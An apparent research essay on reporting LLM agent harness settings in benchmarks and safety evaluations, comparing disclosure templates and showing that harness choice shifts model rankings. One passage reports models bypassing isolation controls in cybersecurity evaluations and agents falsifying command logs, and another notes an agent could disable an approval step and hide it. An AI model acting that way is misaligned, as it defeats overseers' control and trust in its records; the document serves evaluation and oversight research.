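Zhang, Xu and colleagues write in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that researchers rarely disclose the harness, but they don't give a count. The closest figure is Bouke's finding that 79 of 102 agent-safety evaluations don't separate running out of budget from failure. Readers of those 79 evaluations can't tell how often the stopping rule decided the outcome. The finding doesn't show how many papers state the budget limit or any of the other four settings.

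Some studies report these settings. The examples below come from experiments that tested or controlled the reported setting, or whose results depend on it. They show that reporting settings is practical, but not how common it is.

| Setting | Study | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Bai and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | OpenClaw 2026.3.24 in one study and 2026.6.9 in the other |
| Termination | Liu and colleagues | 30 turns per run and 300 seconds per agent |
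| Retries | Lia and Dipta | The harness repeated only failed model calls |
| Tool-error handling | Woo and colleagues | Four forms of each error, with and without guidance |
| Summarization | Chen | Word limits for summaries, from 300 down to 15 |

Researchers have a reason to report the settings they vary, but they can more easily overlook defaults outside a study's main question. For example, a study of retries may describe every repeated payment but never mention summarization because its conversations were short. Without a record of the runs, readers can't confirm that no summarization occurred.

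A setting that isn't in the paper may still be recoverable from the code. There are several possibilities:

- The code sets the value explicitly. A reader can find it without running anything.
- The code leaves the value at its default but includes a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package. A reader can install those versions and print the default.
- The code names the framework without a version. A new installation will probably use the latest release, so the reader has to guess the original one from the date of the experiment.
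- The value came from an environment variable or a hosting service. Neither the code nor the lock file contains it.

LangGraph's recursion limit can fall into the last group. Developers have been able to change its default through an environment variable since about version 0.3.10, according to NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph 0.3.10*. Even an explicit value in published code may not be the limit that applied during the run. In the LangChain forum thread *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error "Recursion limit of 25 reached"*, the user's code sets the limit to 100, and another user suggests that something overwrites it when the run starts.

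### Two cards and a specification

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a Harness Card, a structured, seven-part description of the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a longer record with eight components, plus fields for the version, the model and any changes during a run. The table compares the required fields.

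| Information | Harness Card | Gertler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Framework version | No field | Exact version and release date |
| Termination | Stopping rule, maximum steps and timeouts | Stopping policy, time and resource limits |
| Retries | Retry policy and which errors qualify | Retries |
| Tool-error handling | Error format | No specific field |
| Truncation and summarization | Context limit, ordering and summarization policy | How the harness assembles and compacts context |
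| Changes during a run | No field | Settings at the start and end, and each important change |

The Harness Card covers the five settings better, but it doesn't include the version, so readers can't look up anything the researchers forgot to include. The specification by Gertler and colleagues includes the version and would also record a limit that changed between the code and the run. Its main gap is tool errors. Researchers could describe them under tools or verification, but they could also fill in every required field without saying what the model receives after a timeout. Adding the version and run-level fields to the Harness Card would cover everything in the table.

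HarnessCard, written as one word, is a separate template by He and colleagues. Gertler and colleagues call it the closest predecessor to their own, but object that it combines permissions and sandboxing in one field. They also note that it describes a harness once, at publication. Such a template could record a planned retry limit, but it wouldn't show that a hosting service had replaced that limit during the experiment.

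The worked examples show that a completed form can easily omit important details. Zhang and colleagues include "3-attempt backoff" in their short card but don't list which errors trigger another attempt, although this list is one of their own minimum requirements. A fuller table in the same paper lists the errors, which include timeouts. That detail would be crucial at a refund desk, where a timed-out payment may have gone through. Neither table states what ends a run normally, before it reaches the 50-step limit.

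They also describe their simplest harness as having no retry logic, but the fuller table shows that it allows one retry after malformed output. The table also does not show whether the client libraries retried failed model calls. These omissions probably made little difference to the coding scores, but they show that even researchers writing about disclosure can overlook a retry.

The short example by Gertler and colleagues has similar gaps. It is based on Claude Code and describes a main agent with subagents, but it gives no stopping policy. Its runtime entry gives a timeout but no retries. A supplementary table contains more detailed values. Still, when one field asks for five things, it is easy to supply only three. Separate fields for termination, retries and tool errors would make a missing answer obvious.

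Software can fill in much of the record automatically. Gertler and colleagues recommend this because a document people maintain separately soon becomes outdated. The software should also record settings where they take effect, outside the files the agent can change. Otherwise, an agent that disables an approval step could omit the change from the record.

Even a log of the agent's actions may be wrong. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations. Agents had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small-scale falsifications. A refund test should therefore compare the agent's log with the payment system's own records.

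Gertler and colleagues don't require commercial developers, who may worry about revealing valuable design choices, to publish source code or private prompts, as long as authorized reviewers can inspect the originals. They expect leaderboards and large institutional buyers to be the most likely to demand full records. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but they find no law that requires a common harness record. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for academic papers to omit a stopping rule, since their code is often public.

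### Should everyone use the same harness?

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by running every model in one standard harness. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard already uses common harnesses across nine benchmarks, and the research group Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models on coding tasks. With a fixed harness, a difference between two scores can't come from different step limits or retry rules.

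However, the ranking may apply only to that harness. Zhang and colleagues built three harnesses and ran three models under each, twice, on 100 coding tasks. The minimal harness kept the full history and passed on raw tool errors. The improved one summarized old steps and retried some failures, and the full one added checks and recovery. All three allowed 50 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

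| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model ranks first under each harness. Kimi's lead under the improved harness is only half a point, or one task in 200 attempts, so it could easily be chance. Switching from the minimal to the full harness raised scores by much more, 8.5 to 13 points. The researchers chose models with similar coding scores, which makes the harness look more important than it would in a comparison of weak and strong models. The experiment measured coding success, not safety.

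Safety results can depend just as much on the harness, as they did for GLM-5.3 in Feng and colleagues' tests. A laboratory that tested the model only in Mini-SWE-agent would have missed most of the risk to people who planned to use it in Codex.

A fixed harness does have one advantage over disclosure, which is that it can stop companies from publishing only their best result. A company could test its model in ten harnesses, publish the safest result and describe that harness fully and accurately, even though the result was unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Having someone else choose the harness would prevent it, as would requiring the company to name the harness before testing and report every result.

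A fixed harness is better for ranking models, preferably with a second harness to check whether the ranking holds. But someone deciding whether to deploy a refund desk should test the harness they will use, including its defaults. Both tests need a record of the settings, even with a standard harness, because settings can change between releases. If the maintainers change a retry rule in June, scores from May and July are no longer directly comparable.

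### A record for one run

This invented record covers one request to a two-agent refund desk built in CrewAI. It has the fields above, plus a column for what happened during the run.

| Item | Value | Source of the value | During the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | CrewAI 1.15.29, with a lock file | Researcher | Installed version matched |
| Model | gpt-6-luna for both agents | Researcher | Same model for every call |
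| Termination | 20 iterations per agent; no time limit; stop after five identical tool results | Researcher; default; fixed by CrewAI | Refunder finished after seven iterations |
| Retries | Two after a task-level error; two per failed model call | Defaults | One model call repeated |
| Tool errors | "No reply from the payment system. The refund may have gone through." | Refund tool | One timeout, then a lookup |
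| Long conversations | Summarize the earlier messages | Default | No summary |
| Result | Refund only after an identity check | Researcher's rule | Customer identified and paid once, according to the payment system |

The last column helps identify which defaults could have affected the result. This run never came close to the iteration limit and produced no summary, so those settings probably had no effect. The retry and the timeout did occur, so anyone comparing this run with another should check how the other system handled them.

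A paper with 640 runs can give the settings once, without printing such a table for every run, and then report how many runs reached a limit, repeated a call, received a tool error or continued from a summary. It should give these counts separately for harmful runs. If 3% of all runs but 40% of harmful ones continued from a summary, the researchers would know to test the default summary setting next.

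Counts don't work for defaults that affect every run, such as built-in prompts and the text one agent receives from another. For those, researchers can save the complete first request to each agent's model. That file would show the instructions the framework added, the available tools and whether the identity rule was still there after the handoff.
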